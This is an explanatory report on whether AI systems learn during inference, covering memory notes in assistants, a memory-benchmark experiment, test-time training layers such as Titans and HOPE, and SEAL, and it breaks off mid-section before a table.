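# Do AI systems that learn from their users improve themselves during inference?

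## Training, inference and four questions to ask of a learning system

Developers normally finish training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, before they release it, and what users type does not change the model while it is running. Some newer systems work differently: some assistants keep notes on their users, some models adjust part of themselves while reading a long document, and some companies retrain their products on user behaviour every few hours. People disagree about whether any of these systems improves itself while in use, and a fair amount of the disagreement is about what the words mean.

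### Weights, training and inference

The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers, describes training as a process in which an algorithm responds to the model's mistakes by changing the strength of various connections so that the model performs better.

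A model with a single weight can illustrate a training step. The model estimates a taxi fare in dollars by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a weight, w, which is currently 2. For a 3-kilometre ride it outputs 6 dollars, but the real fare was 9. A common measure of the error is the squared error, (9 − 3w)², which here is 9. Its slope at w = 2 is −2 × 3 × (9 − 6) = −18, and the minus sign means that raising w slightly would reduce the error. The training program therefore raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.01, the weight becomes 2.18, the estimate for the same ride rises to 6.54, and the squared error falls to about 6.05. Training a language model repeats this kind of step across billions of weights. In the first stage of training, the error reflects how badly the model predicted the next piece of text.

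Inference is running the model to get an output. For a 10-kilometre ride, the taxi model multiplies 10 by 2.18 and returns 21.80. This doesn't change w, so the model gets no better at pricing rides, however many it prices this way.

A language model with fixed weights can still behave differently from one minute to the next, because its output depends on its context, the text available to it while it answers. If a user mentions that her firm writes dates with the day first, the model will probably do so for the rest of the conversation. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020, as the first demonstration that language models can learn from text in this way. The largest contexts have since grown to one or two million tokens (word fragments), and two million is about 25 novels' worth. The context is lost when the session ends unless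 other software has stored it. Assistants with memory save notes outside the model and put them back into the context later. A model can also use extra computation during inference to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, which often improves the answer without changing the weights.

### Learning in deployment without learning in inference

Deployment is the period in which a model serves real users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. The developer trains CodeBot on code up to a cutoff date, fixes the weights, tests the model for safety and ability, and releases it. Users then work with the same CodeBot for months. It doesn't know about software libraries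 released after the cutoff, and it repeats a mistake that a user has already corrected a hundred times. Eventually the developer collects feedback, then trains, tests and releases a second version. Freezing the weights guarantees that users get the same model that was tested. If a model keeps changing after the tests, their results can go out of date.

Some developers promise customers that they will keep a model's weights frozen. *Model IDs and versioning*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, commits the company to never updating the weights behind an existing model identifier; a new version gets a new identifier. It also warns that the systems around the weights can change, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the logic that selects the output. A customer may therefore see slight changes in behaviour that don't come from learning.

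Real projects are less orderly than the four steps suggest. The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the phases of an AI system's life from planning to retirement and adds that they often repeat and are "not necessarily sequential". According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, developers also run inference before release, during the build phase, to evaluate a version of the model. The same explanation notes that operators may train a system once, periodically or continually.

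This overlap is why "during deployment" and "during inference" mean different things. Suppose version A of CodeBot is serving users, and from Monday its operator records which suggestions they accept and reject. On Wednesday a separate group of computers uses that record to adjust a copy of the weights, producing version B. Version A keeps serving users until Friday, when the operator tests B and switches the traffic over. CodeBot the product has now learned from its users during deployment, but not during inference, because the model's weights stayed fixed while it generated each answer. This would still be true if the whole cycle took an hour.

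Weights change during inference only if the model adjusts some of them while processing its current input, as in test-time training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a future CodeBot whose weights update as users accept or reject its suggestions, with deployment and training merging into a single process. It is unclear from this description whether the update happens while the model computes an answer or in a training job running alongside. The difference may matter little to regulators, because in both cases the model in use has drifted from the one they tested, but it is the first thing to establish when asking whether the system improves itself during inference.

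### What people mean by "self-improving"

"Improve themselves during inference" can mean at least four things. The weakest is adapting within a task, as when a coding assistant writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and gets it right on the second attempt. The improvement is real, but it exists only in the context, so the next session starts without it.

Kargwal uses "self-improving" in a stronger sense in *Self-improving agents*, a guide on the website of the software vendor Arize, reserving the term for systems whose changes persist. Kargwal holds that retries and reflection within a run can help without changing anything for future runs. Many systems that meet this definition keep the model's weights fixed and change the scaffold, which is the software and instructions around the model. Transformer holds that learning, at its core, is what happens when a model updates its weights,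 so a chatbot that consults stored notes has not learned from its mistakes. An assistant that keeps notes can therefore count as self-improving under Kargwal's definition and as unable to learn under Transformer's, though both would agree on how it works.

A system might also direct its own learning. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that present systems fail badly at this. According to the paper, models "learn essentially *nothing*" once deployed, and what people call machine learning is largely work that human experts do for the machine. The paper separates learning by observation (System A) from learning by action (System B), and adds a controller, System M, which decides what to attend to, which kind of learning to use and when to switch. A toddler with a new toy makes these choices herself. She may poke at it, watch another child,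 follow an adult's instructions or stop and imagine what else it could do.

With a language model, people do the controller's job. Engineers gather and filter the data. They also set the order of training, which starts with a very long phase of predicting text, followed by a separate phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. They measure the result and change the recipe if it is poor. The authors write that, in this sense, "System M is implemented through humans", meaning researchers, engineers and students. The authors name three abilities that animals have and current AI lacks: selecting one's own training data, switching flexibly between modes of learning, and sensing one's own performance.

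The paper presents an argument and a blueprint but no experiment. It acknowledges models that adapt at run time, but calls these methods minor variations on a rigid system compared with children, who learn a whole language as they go about their lives. It also judges that fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away. It gives no method for this estimate, but its account of who does the learning now doesn't depend on the date. The proposed design is also less self-directed than it first looks. System M would stay fixed for the learner's whole life. An outer process, loosely modelled on evolution, would shape it over very many simulated lives, and humans would still write the goal of that process and build the environments. It therefore seems better to ask who controls each part of the learning than whether a system is autonomous.

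The most ambitious meaning is recursive self-improvement, in which a gain makes the system better at producing further gains. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, though he described the mechanism as early as 1959, according to a timeline by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In the passage, reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth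 century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

The forecast failed, but that does not refute the argument. The argument's weakness is that its premise, that a machine can design a better one, does not establish how much better the new machine would be or how soon it would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph, treats the matter as one of growth rates, of what a system gets back when it reinvests its cognitive work in itself. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded his book of the same name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) imagines a "seed AI" that makes a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. In his scenario, each cycle is faster than the one before, until within "weeks, hours" the AI vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant domain.

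In the later book, Bostrom sorted possible transitions from human-level to superintelligent machines by speed. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These ranges omit weeks, which his essay had mentioned. Here, "fast takeoff" has a slightly wider meaning, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months. Whether learning from users could cause a fast takeoff is a separate question that requires evidence about actual systems.

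### The four questions

Since one word covers so much, it helps to put the same questions to every system that supposedly improves itself in use:

1. When does the change happen: while the model computes an answer, between answers while the product stays in service, or before release?
2. How long does the change last, and how many users does it reach?
3. Who directs it, in the sense of choosing the material, the method and the measure of success?
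4. Does it speed up later improvement?

These four questions are this report's working test and are not an agreed standard. The fourth needs some care, because almost any useful tool speeds up its makers' work a little. *Superintelligence 6* gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This is feedback, but it is too small to call an explosion. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. An answer to the fourth question should therefore give the size of this effect wherever someone has measured it.

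A thermostat is a reasonable first check of the four questions because the answers should be simple. It typically switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. It responds to the room all day, but its rule never changes, so nothing improves and the other three questions don't apply. In Dupoux and colleagues' terms, this is control theory, where engineers solve the problem at design time.

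A more advanced thermostat might estimate how fast the house warms up and start the boiler early enough to reach 20 degrees by seven in the morning. This is adaptive control, in which a controller estimates some of its parameters while running. The change happens during use, lasts until someone resets the device, and affects one house. The manufacturer chose what the device estimates, how it does so and what counts as success. A better estimate of the heating rate doesn't make the thermostat better at estimating. The thermostat therefore learns from experience during operation and keeps what it learns, but nobody worries that it is improving itself in Good's sense.

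For a student learning calculus, nearly all the answers are different. She changes while she works, with no separate training phase, though some of the change happens later. Dupoux and colleagues cite research that links the replay of recent experience during sleep to the consolidation of memory. What she learns may last for years, but not forever. In the Transformer article, the writer reports having passed calculus twelve years earlier and expects to fail spectacularly if quizzed today. The student's knowledge also stays with her until she explains it to somebody, whereas a developer can copy updated weights to every user of a product at once.

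The student and her teacher both direct her learning. The teacher sets the syllabus and marks the exam, while the student decides which problems to practise, notices when she is lost and asks for help. Judged by the three missing abilities, she directs much of her own learning, even though school taught her some of her study methods.

Her learning also compounds, up to a point. Algebra made calculus easier to learn, and calculus will make physics easier. If she learns to read twice as fast, she can finish the next textbook in half the time, but finishing it won't double her speed again.

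## Assistants that keep notes while their weights stay fixed

An assistant that keeps notes can serve a user better in October than it did in June, even though its weights have not changed. It reads the notes as part of its context and uses them through in-context learning, an ability it already had at release.

If a shopkeeper tells a capable model that item KX-14 belongs in the kitchen department, GR-02 in garden and KX-90 in kitchen, then asks where GR-77 goes, the model answers "garden". Nobody trained it on this shop's codes. It picks up the pattern from the text while computing the answer. In some simplified models, this computation mathematically resembles a step of training. The model loses the pattern when the chat ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, likens this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but forms no new ones.

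### How a note gets into a later answer

Suppose a user plans a dinner party with an assistant on Monday and mentions that she is vegetarian. A typical memory system then works like this:

1. During or after the chat, the software runs the model on the conversation with an instruction to pick out what may matter later. This is ordinary inference, and its output is a short note: "The user is vegetarian."
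2. The software saves the note in a database, outside the model, under her account.
3. On Thursday she opens a new chat and asks for a restaurant. The software searches the database, either for shared words or for similar meaning, and copies the note into the context beside her question.
4. The model processes both and suggests vegetarian restaurants.

If she had deleted the note on Wednesday, Thursday's list might have included a steakhouse. Fetching stored text for a model this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Meta researchers introduced in 2020. Transformer explains that Claude's memory of its users is a database used this way.

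OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) traces how ChatGPT's note-taking has changed. In April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It missed details that users didn't flag, and its notes became outdated. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes notes from past chats without being asked. The 2026 version also revises notes as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip becomes a note about a past one. Users can read a summary of what the system has stored and correct it.

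In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. These tests measure only how well ChatGPT uses what it has stored about a person, not its general ability to reason or write. The scores rose because OpenAI's engineers built a better memory system, so they are poor evidence that the assistant improved itself.

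### Dots and Muse

Memory matters more for the agents that several companies launched in the autumn of 2026. These AI systems use tools such as a browser to carry out tasks, and they keep working after the user closes the app. Shivam points out in *Chatbots to always-on AI* (2026) that such an agent has to keep enough context to resume work later, whereas a chatbot for single questions does not.

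Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent learns from conversations and gets "sharper along the way". It can act on details that a user mentioned once, for example by checking her friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, which also holds her data.

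OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model and have their own cloud computers. Users can reach their dots in the ChatGPT app or, since late October, by text message in a limited trial. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that both routes share one memory. OpenAI claims that dots learn from user feedback, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. When a dot has no task, it does research in the background through connected apps, but it can't send messages or change anything then.

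"Learns" in these announcements most likely means that the agent keeps notes. Meta lets a user tell Muse to "forget" specific things, which is easy if they are stored as sentences but hard if training has spread them over billions of weights. Meta also has a separate opt-out for the use of people's interactions to train its models. Still, the companies' descriptions are marketing and leave out most of the engineering, so they are weak evidence about how much these agents improve with use.

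### An experiment with a frozen model and a growing store of lessons

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured such a gain in *Learning on the Job*. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment, so they had a stake in a good result. But they have released their test software and data, so others can check it.

The experiments used the banking tasks of τ-bench, a public test for AI agents. In each of 97 tasks, the agent talks to a simulated bank customer, played by another language model from a hidden script. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and it passes if the database ends up in the correct state. It has to find the bank's rules by keyword search in about 700 policy documents. The best published systems pass about 25% of the time, and only about 40% even when the documents needed for the task are pasted into their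 instructions.

The baseline agent could search all the policy documents but kept nothing between conversations, so any gain over it came from the notes and not from access to the bank's rules. The researchers then added Spark and gave the agent one of two kinds of feedback after each conversation: verdicts, which were only pass or fail, or corrections, which also included the right sequence of actions after a failure.

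The same model then wrote its lesson, usually as a single sentence of the form "when the customer does this, then do that". After a failure where the only feedback was a verdict, it could write down what to avoid but not what to do instead. The software ignored any notes the agent tried to save mid-conversation, to keep confident mistakes out of the saved notes. In later conversations, the agent was reminded once to search the notes, but had to do the search itself.

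Each agent worked through the full set of 97 tasks four times. The researchers tested Mistral Large, whose weights are public, and Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model. To save money, they did not test the verdict-only version with Sonnet 5.

| Model and feedback | Tasks passed, round 1 | Tasks passed, round 4 | Pass rate over all four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6 | 7 | 0.064 |
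| Mistral Large, verdicts | 5 | 14 | 0.103 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 9 | 23 | 0.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 22 | 24 | 0.248 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 26 | 48 | 0.397 |

The rise from 0.248 to 0.397 is in what the paper calls "single-trial success", which is an average over all four rounds, not a measure of first attempts. In round 1, before the store held anything about a given task, Sonnet 5 did about as well with memory as without it. By round 4, the version with memory passed twice as many tasks. The average gain was 0.149 (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.211). For Mistral Large with verdicts alone, the gain was 0.039 (0.008 to 0.072), which is much less certain. Each version ran only once, and the intervals don't account for any variation between runs.

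Corrections helped most with tasks the agent had been unable to pass. Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 of the 97 tasks in every round. It passed 22 of these at least once with corrections, but only 5 with just pass/fail verdicts, because an agent told only that it failed still has to find the right answer by chance. The verdict-only agent was better at retaining what it had found by itself, though. After passing a task, it passed it again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent with corrections.

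The agent met each task four times, and when it failed and was given corrections, it copied the correct actions into its notes word for word, so it may just have been looking up answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation before a rule can help. They also swapped the finished notes between the models. Mistral Large scored 0.289 with Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 0.170 while building its own, and Sonnet 5 scored 0.314 with Mistral Large's notes.

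The swap shows that another model can use the notes, but not that the notes help with new problems, because both models faced the same 97 tasks again. The round 1 results are more informative. When the agents reached the later tasks in that round, the store already held lessons from most of the others, yet the agents with memory did no better in the round than chance would explain. The researchers suspect that the benchmark explains this, since each task depends on its own rule. They may well be right, and many real jobs do consist of recurring cases. But the experiment measures how well an agent handles a case it has seen before, with feedback that is always correct, whereas feedback from real customers arrives late, is wrong or doesn't arrive at all.

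### Would enough notes replace training?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks notes will never be enough for whole jobs. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a student who plays the saxophone for one session, her first, and writes down what she learned. Another beginner studies the notes, has her own session and adds to them for the next student. Patel claims that no text these students could write, however many of them contributed, would let a newcomer play well on the first try. He thinks the brain itself eventually has to learn from experience, and he expects the same to be true of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

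The argument assumes that part of a skill can't be put into words and that whoever reads the notes is a beginner. The first assumption is hard to deny for the saxophone but less clear for office work, where a bank's rule about which card to offer fits into a sentence. The second seems weaker, because a language model comes to a new workplace with a great deal of general skill from its training. It is perhaps closer to a professional saxophonist reading a band's notes on its arrangements. Those notes can help her a lot, though they would help much less if the job required an instrument she had never played.

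Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects the premise that AI needs a new way of learning. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers, and predicting that continued scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims more modestly that models at roughly their present level would transform the world even if nobody solved continual learning.

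One way scaling could do this is through longer context, which might let a model work from the full record of its experience instead of a summary. If a job produces 30,000 tokens a day, a context of two million tokens holds about 67 days of it, and 15 million tokens would hold 500 days, which is long enough for most people to learn a job. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth of context lengths at 30 times a year and adds that models are getting much better at using them, though very long contexts are still slow and expensive to run. The largest contexts have grown less evenly than this figure suggests. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro already held about two million tokens, as much as the largest contexts available in January 2026.

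*Prosaic Continual Learning*, another online essay, defends a similar position, that context and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It argues this partly on the grounds that attempts to train a model on a day's experience usually end in catastrophic forgetting or very small changes. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* doubts that any amount of context would suffice. On this view, a model uses its context to choose among hypotheses that its training has equipped it to consider, so more text can improve the choice but can't add a hypothesis that is missing.

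The banking results don't settle this. Notes doubled Sonnet 5's passes on cases it had met before, which is more than many people would expect from one-sentence rules. But bank rules are about the easiest thing to put into notes, so we can't infer much from them about skills like playing the saxophone. A better test would compare notes with training on the same experience, using a skill that the model lacks and nobody can easily describe.

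### The slow path from a chat to the weights

Chats can still affect the weights of the model's next version, as in the CodeBot example. People or other models rate answers or pick out the good ones, and the developer trains the new version to imitate the good answers or uses the ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic collects successful sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and trains each monthly model on them.

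Whether a chat may be used for training depends on the provider's terms and the user's settings. Meta may train its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. OpenAI notes that locking a chat behind a PIN, a feature it added in October 2026, doesn't change ChatGPT's model-improvement setting, so hiding a conversation from other people who use the same phone doesn't withdraw it from training. Deleting a note changes what the assistant retrieves later, but it can't undo training that has already taken place on the original chat.

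A leading laboratory could shorten this path until its main model updated from live use, but there is little sign that one has done so. Between late September and the end of October 2026, OpenAI's release notes list new models as separate, dated releases, including GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. None of these entries describes weights that change as people use the model. OpenAI could still have made smaller, unannounced updates between releases. Anthropic has ruled out such updates for the models covered by its promise never to change the weights behind an existing model identifier. Patel, writing after June 2026, also treats a base model that updates every day as a future development.

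Some smaller companies talk as if models that keep training had already arrived. On *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, the host quotes the website of Engram, a start-up that works on memory, as claiming that its models are "always training". Asked what this means, co-founder Jessy Lin says the bottleneck is now less raw intelligence than understanding new and changing contexts. That explains why someone might want such a model, but not whether its weights change while customers use it.

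### The four questions

When an assistant keeps notes, the change happens between answers. The model writes a note by inference, during a chat or in the background, and behaves differently once the software puts that note into a later context. An assistant with memory therefore does improve during deployment, and inference even produces the improvement, but the improvement is stored in a database and the weights stay fixed.

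A note lasts until a user deletes it or the system revises it. It normally affects one person, since Muse and ChatGPT keep each user's memories separate. That separation is a design choice, and Spark instead shares one store with every agent that connects to it. The swap between Mistral Large and Sonnet 5 shows that a lesson can stay in use after the model that wrote it is replaced.

The model determines what a note contains, and with dreaming it does so without a request from the user. People decide nearly everything else, including when the model takes notes and what counts as a good one. In the banking experiment, the researchers even prescribed the form of the sentence, and the verdicts came from the benchmark.

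The available evidence suggests that notes speed up later improvement only slightly, if at all. Good notes on a user save her from repeating herself and may help her get more done. But the lessons in the banking experiment barely helped with tasks the agent hadn't seen before, and the agent couldn't change how it learned. ChatGPT's note-taking did get better, but OpenAI's staff had redesigned it.

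## Models that change their own weights as they read

A model with test-time training layers stores what it learns in its weights, rather than in a database as an assistant with memory does. It changes those weights while it is still processing its input, so it literally learns during inference. But only part of the model changes, and that part normally returns to its starting values when the input ends.

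Sun, Li and Dalal (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed these layers as a way to process long texts with less computation. Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention. Attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the work. Recurrent networks avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary, called a hidden state, and revising it at each token, but the summary can hold only a limited amount of information. Sun and colleagues made the hidden state a small model with its own weights, and updated those weights with a training step as each part of the text came in.

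### One update in numbers

For each token, the layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the key is a cue and the value is what the memory should return when a similar cue comes up. In a rental contract, the key might stand for "the deposit" and the value for the sum. In the simplest version, the memory is a grid of weights, S, and the layer changes it by this rule:

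S_t = S_(t−1) − η(S_(t−1)k_t − v_t)k_tᵀ

S_(t−1) is the memory before token t, S_t is the memory after it, and k_t and v_t are the token's key and value. Multiplying the old memory by the key gives the memory's prediction of the value, so the bracket contains the error. The step size, η, sets how much of the error to correct at once. The raised T turns the key into a row, so that the error times the key has the same shape as S and the correction falls on the weights that produced the prediction. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula, which researchers call the delta rule, as a training step on the squared error, the same kind of step that adjusted the taxi model's single weight.

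Suppose each value is a single number and S is a row of two weights, both 0 at first. The text contains a pair with key (1, 0) and value 2, and η is 0.5. The memory predicts 0 for this key, so the error is −2, and the rule changes S from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The prediction is now 1 and the error is −1. The error halves each time the pair appears, so a second appearance changes S to (1.5, 0) and raises the prediction to 1.5.

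Suppose the next token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 0. This key overlaps with the first, so the memory predicts 0.9 for it, and correcting that error changes S to (1.23, −0.36). The prediction for the first key drops from 1.5 to 1.23, although nothing in the text contradicted it. This is a small example of forgetting, which much of the work on these systems is meant to limit.

The numbers in S are called fast weights because they change as the model reads. The weights that turn tokens into keys and values are called slow weights because they stay fixed during inference. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) calls training S the inner loop and training the larger network the outer loop. The developer runs the outer loop before release to adjust the slow weights so that the inner loop's updates are useful. After release, only the inner loop runs, and it produces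 a different sequence of fast weights for every input.

### How far attention resembles training

Linear attention, a cheaper relative of the attention in ordinary transformers, also keeps a grid of numbers and changes it at every token. In the simplest case its rule is S_t = S_(t−1) + ηv_tk_tᵀ. It adds each new pair without checking what the memory already predicts. With the numbers from the example, the two rules make these predictions for the key (1, 0), whose correct value is 2:

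| Times the pair has appeared | Delta rule | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 |

The first step is identical because an empty memory predicts 0, which makes the error −v. For the same reason, linear attention matches one training step on a whole prompt. Suppose a prompt contains several examples and we take one step on all of them together, starting from S = 0. Every prediction is 0, so the step gives S = η(v_1k_1ᵀ + v_2k_2ᵀ + …). Linear attention reaches the same sum by adding the pairs one by one. If the keys are the shopkeeper's item codes and the values are the departments, we can describe reading the prompt as a training step on those examples. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues developed this idea in 2023.

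The argument is hard to extend to full-size models because it assumes that each key holds a question and each value holds the matching answer. In a large model, many layers mix information from many tokens before a given layer sees any of it, so this pairing isn't guaranteed. Large models also mostly use softmax attention, which stores every key and value separately and returns an average of the values, weighted towards those whose keys best match the current query. Behrouz and colleagues show that this average also solves a regression problem, but the layer computes the solution directly from the stored pairs, with no gradient steps and no grid S to update. The similarity helps explain how a model can pick up a pattern from its prompt, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT trains itself whenever someone types an example.

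What counts as "weights" is also less clear than it first seems. The S in a test-time training layer is both a hidden state, which every recurrent network has, and the weights of a small model, which a training step adjusts. If S counts as weights, then these models learn during inference, and linear attention probably does too, but if S is merely working memory, no weights change. It seems more useful to ask what S can do for the model and how long it lasts than what to call it.

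### Titans: a memory network beside a fixed core

In *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), three Google researchers replaced the grid with a small neural network, M, that can store more complicated associations. They also changed the update. Written with letters that match the rule above, it has two lines:

U_t = β_tU_(t−1) − η_t × (slope of the error at token t)

M_t = (1 − α_t)M_(t−1) + U_t

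The slope is large when the memory predicts the token's value badly, and the researchers call it surprise. If M changed only when surprise was high, it could miss what follows. For example, a report might say "the cause of the crash was unexpected" and give the cause a sentence later in ordinary words. The term β_tU_(t−1) carries some of the earlier surprise forward, so M keeps storing information for a while. The other new term, α_t, is a forgetting rate between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 erases the old memory. The model uses slow weights to compute new values of α, β and η from each token.

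A typical version of Titans processes a text in segments. It uses the current segment to query M, joins the result to the segment, runs attention over both, and then updates M. Only M's weights change during inference. The parts that stay fixed include the weights that produce keys and values, a set of "persistent" entries that hold general knowledge of the task, and the attention weights, although attention's output still varies with the segment.

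The researchers built versions with 170 million to 760 million parameters (weights, in effect) and trained them on texts of about 4,000 tokens. In one test, the model had to retrieve a number hidden in a long, distracting text. When the text was 16,000 tokens long, the version of Titans described above found the number 97.4% of the time, compared with 4.4% for Sun and colleagues' earlier layer and 5.4% for a model using the delta rule. In these experiments, the additions to the update improved performance. On a harder long-context test, the memory module alone scored 92.7%, but its score fell to 85.6% without forgetting and to 85.3% when a plain grid replaced the network.

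Finding a number in a text shows that M retains what it reads, but not that the updates make the model more capable. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tested this in *Titans Revisited*, using a small model of their own because Google had not released its code. They trained it on 30% of a collection of news articles, froze everything except the memory, and let the memory keep updating on unseen articles. The task was to fill in missing words. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further passes it slowly got worse. They suspect that the frozen part kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory.

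This result is weaker evidence against Titans than it may seem. The memory module helped in the other experiments. When the task was to rank films a user might watch next, it raised the score from 0.34 to 0.44, though a standard recommendation model did slightly better. The experiments also used short sequences of 128 to 512 tokens, which leave little need for a long-term memory. Still, the result fits the design. The outer loop prepares M to hold the details of one text, and there is no particular reason this should lead to a better general grasp of news articles.

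### HOPE: several speeds of change

In a standard transformer, attention responds to every token, while the feedforward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, never change after release. Behrouz and colleagues designed HOPE, the model in *Nested Learning*, with blocks that update at different intervals between these extremes. One block might adjust its weights every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. A fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has stored. A slower block may still hold the lost material, and if the two are suitably connected, the fast block can partly recover it.

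HOPE also contains a modified version of Titans that changes more of its own parts as it reads. Titans uses slow weights to turn each token into a key and a value, whereas HOPE uses small memories that change during reading, along with the memory that uses those keys and values. These small memories also set the step size and the forgetting rate, and the model itself generates the target values for their updates. This part of HOPE is called self-modifying, which is fair in that the model's way of learning changes as it reads. But researchers designed the rule for changing it, and training before release sets each memory's starting state.

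HOPE was trained from scratch at 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. At the larger size, it averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer trained on the same data. The transformer was still better at recalling exact details, scoring 67.3% to HOPE's 41.9% on one test of extracting facts from text. A transformer can look back at the original tokens, whereas a fixed-size memory like HOPE's has to compress what it reads.

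HOPE's most striking long-context result comes from BABILong, a benchmark that requires a model to combine facts scattered through very long documents. HOPE maintained its performance up to 10 million tokens, while Titans' performance dropped after 1 million and large models such as GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. The comparison favoured HOPE over the large models because the researchers had trained the small models on the benchmark's task beforehand, but not the large ones. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that small models, including HOPE, can do much worse without this training.

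Another experiment comes closer to learning a skill. The researchers took Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, gave their feedforward blocks several update speeds and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. They used models of this kind to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English, with teaching material for both languages in the context. The comparison model, which had only ordinary in-context learning, translated much worse when it received one language after the other than when it received each alone. The version with three additional speeds received both languages and translated almost as well as the comparison model had with each alone.

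Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning already existed and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He said that people still have to feed such a model neatly packaged data, and that a system with several learning parts is hard to control because it is difficult to tell which part caused an error. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought HOPE, which has up to 1.3 billion parameters, was far from useful on anything beyond toy tasks.

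Paxton's figure leaves out the altered Llama models, although even 8 billion parameters is small by current standards. Liu's criticism is harder to answer, and the researchers largely agree with it. They write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, and they regard it as a natural consequence of compressing experience into limited space. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz whether the work was enough for continual learning, he said it might be, but he doubted it. The translation result suggests that forgetting less can help a good deal. But the researchers chose the languages, assembled the lessons and set the test, which Liu thinks a real learner would have to do for itself.

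### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained models to write "self-edits", which are instructions and material for their own training. For example, if a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after six years of construction, a self-edit might include the sentence "Work on the bridge began around 1926." Training on such restatements and inferences usually teaches a model more than training on the passage alone.

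The method has two loops, and both change weights:

1. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit. Software then trains a small adapter on this material, which gives an updated model. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
2. In the outer loop, the researchers sample five self-edits for each passage, try each one separately and pick the one that helped most. They then train the model to write more like it. This is reinforcement learning, with the reward depending on how much the updated model improved.

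The outer loop ran for two rounds, with 50 passages in each, on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after training on either a single passage or 200 passages together.

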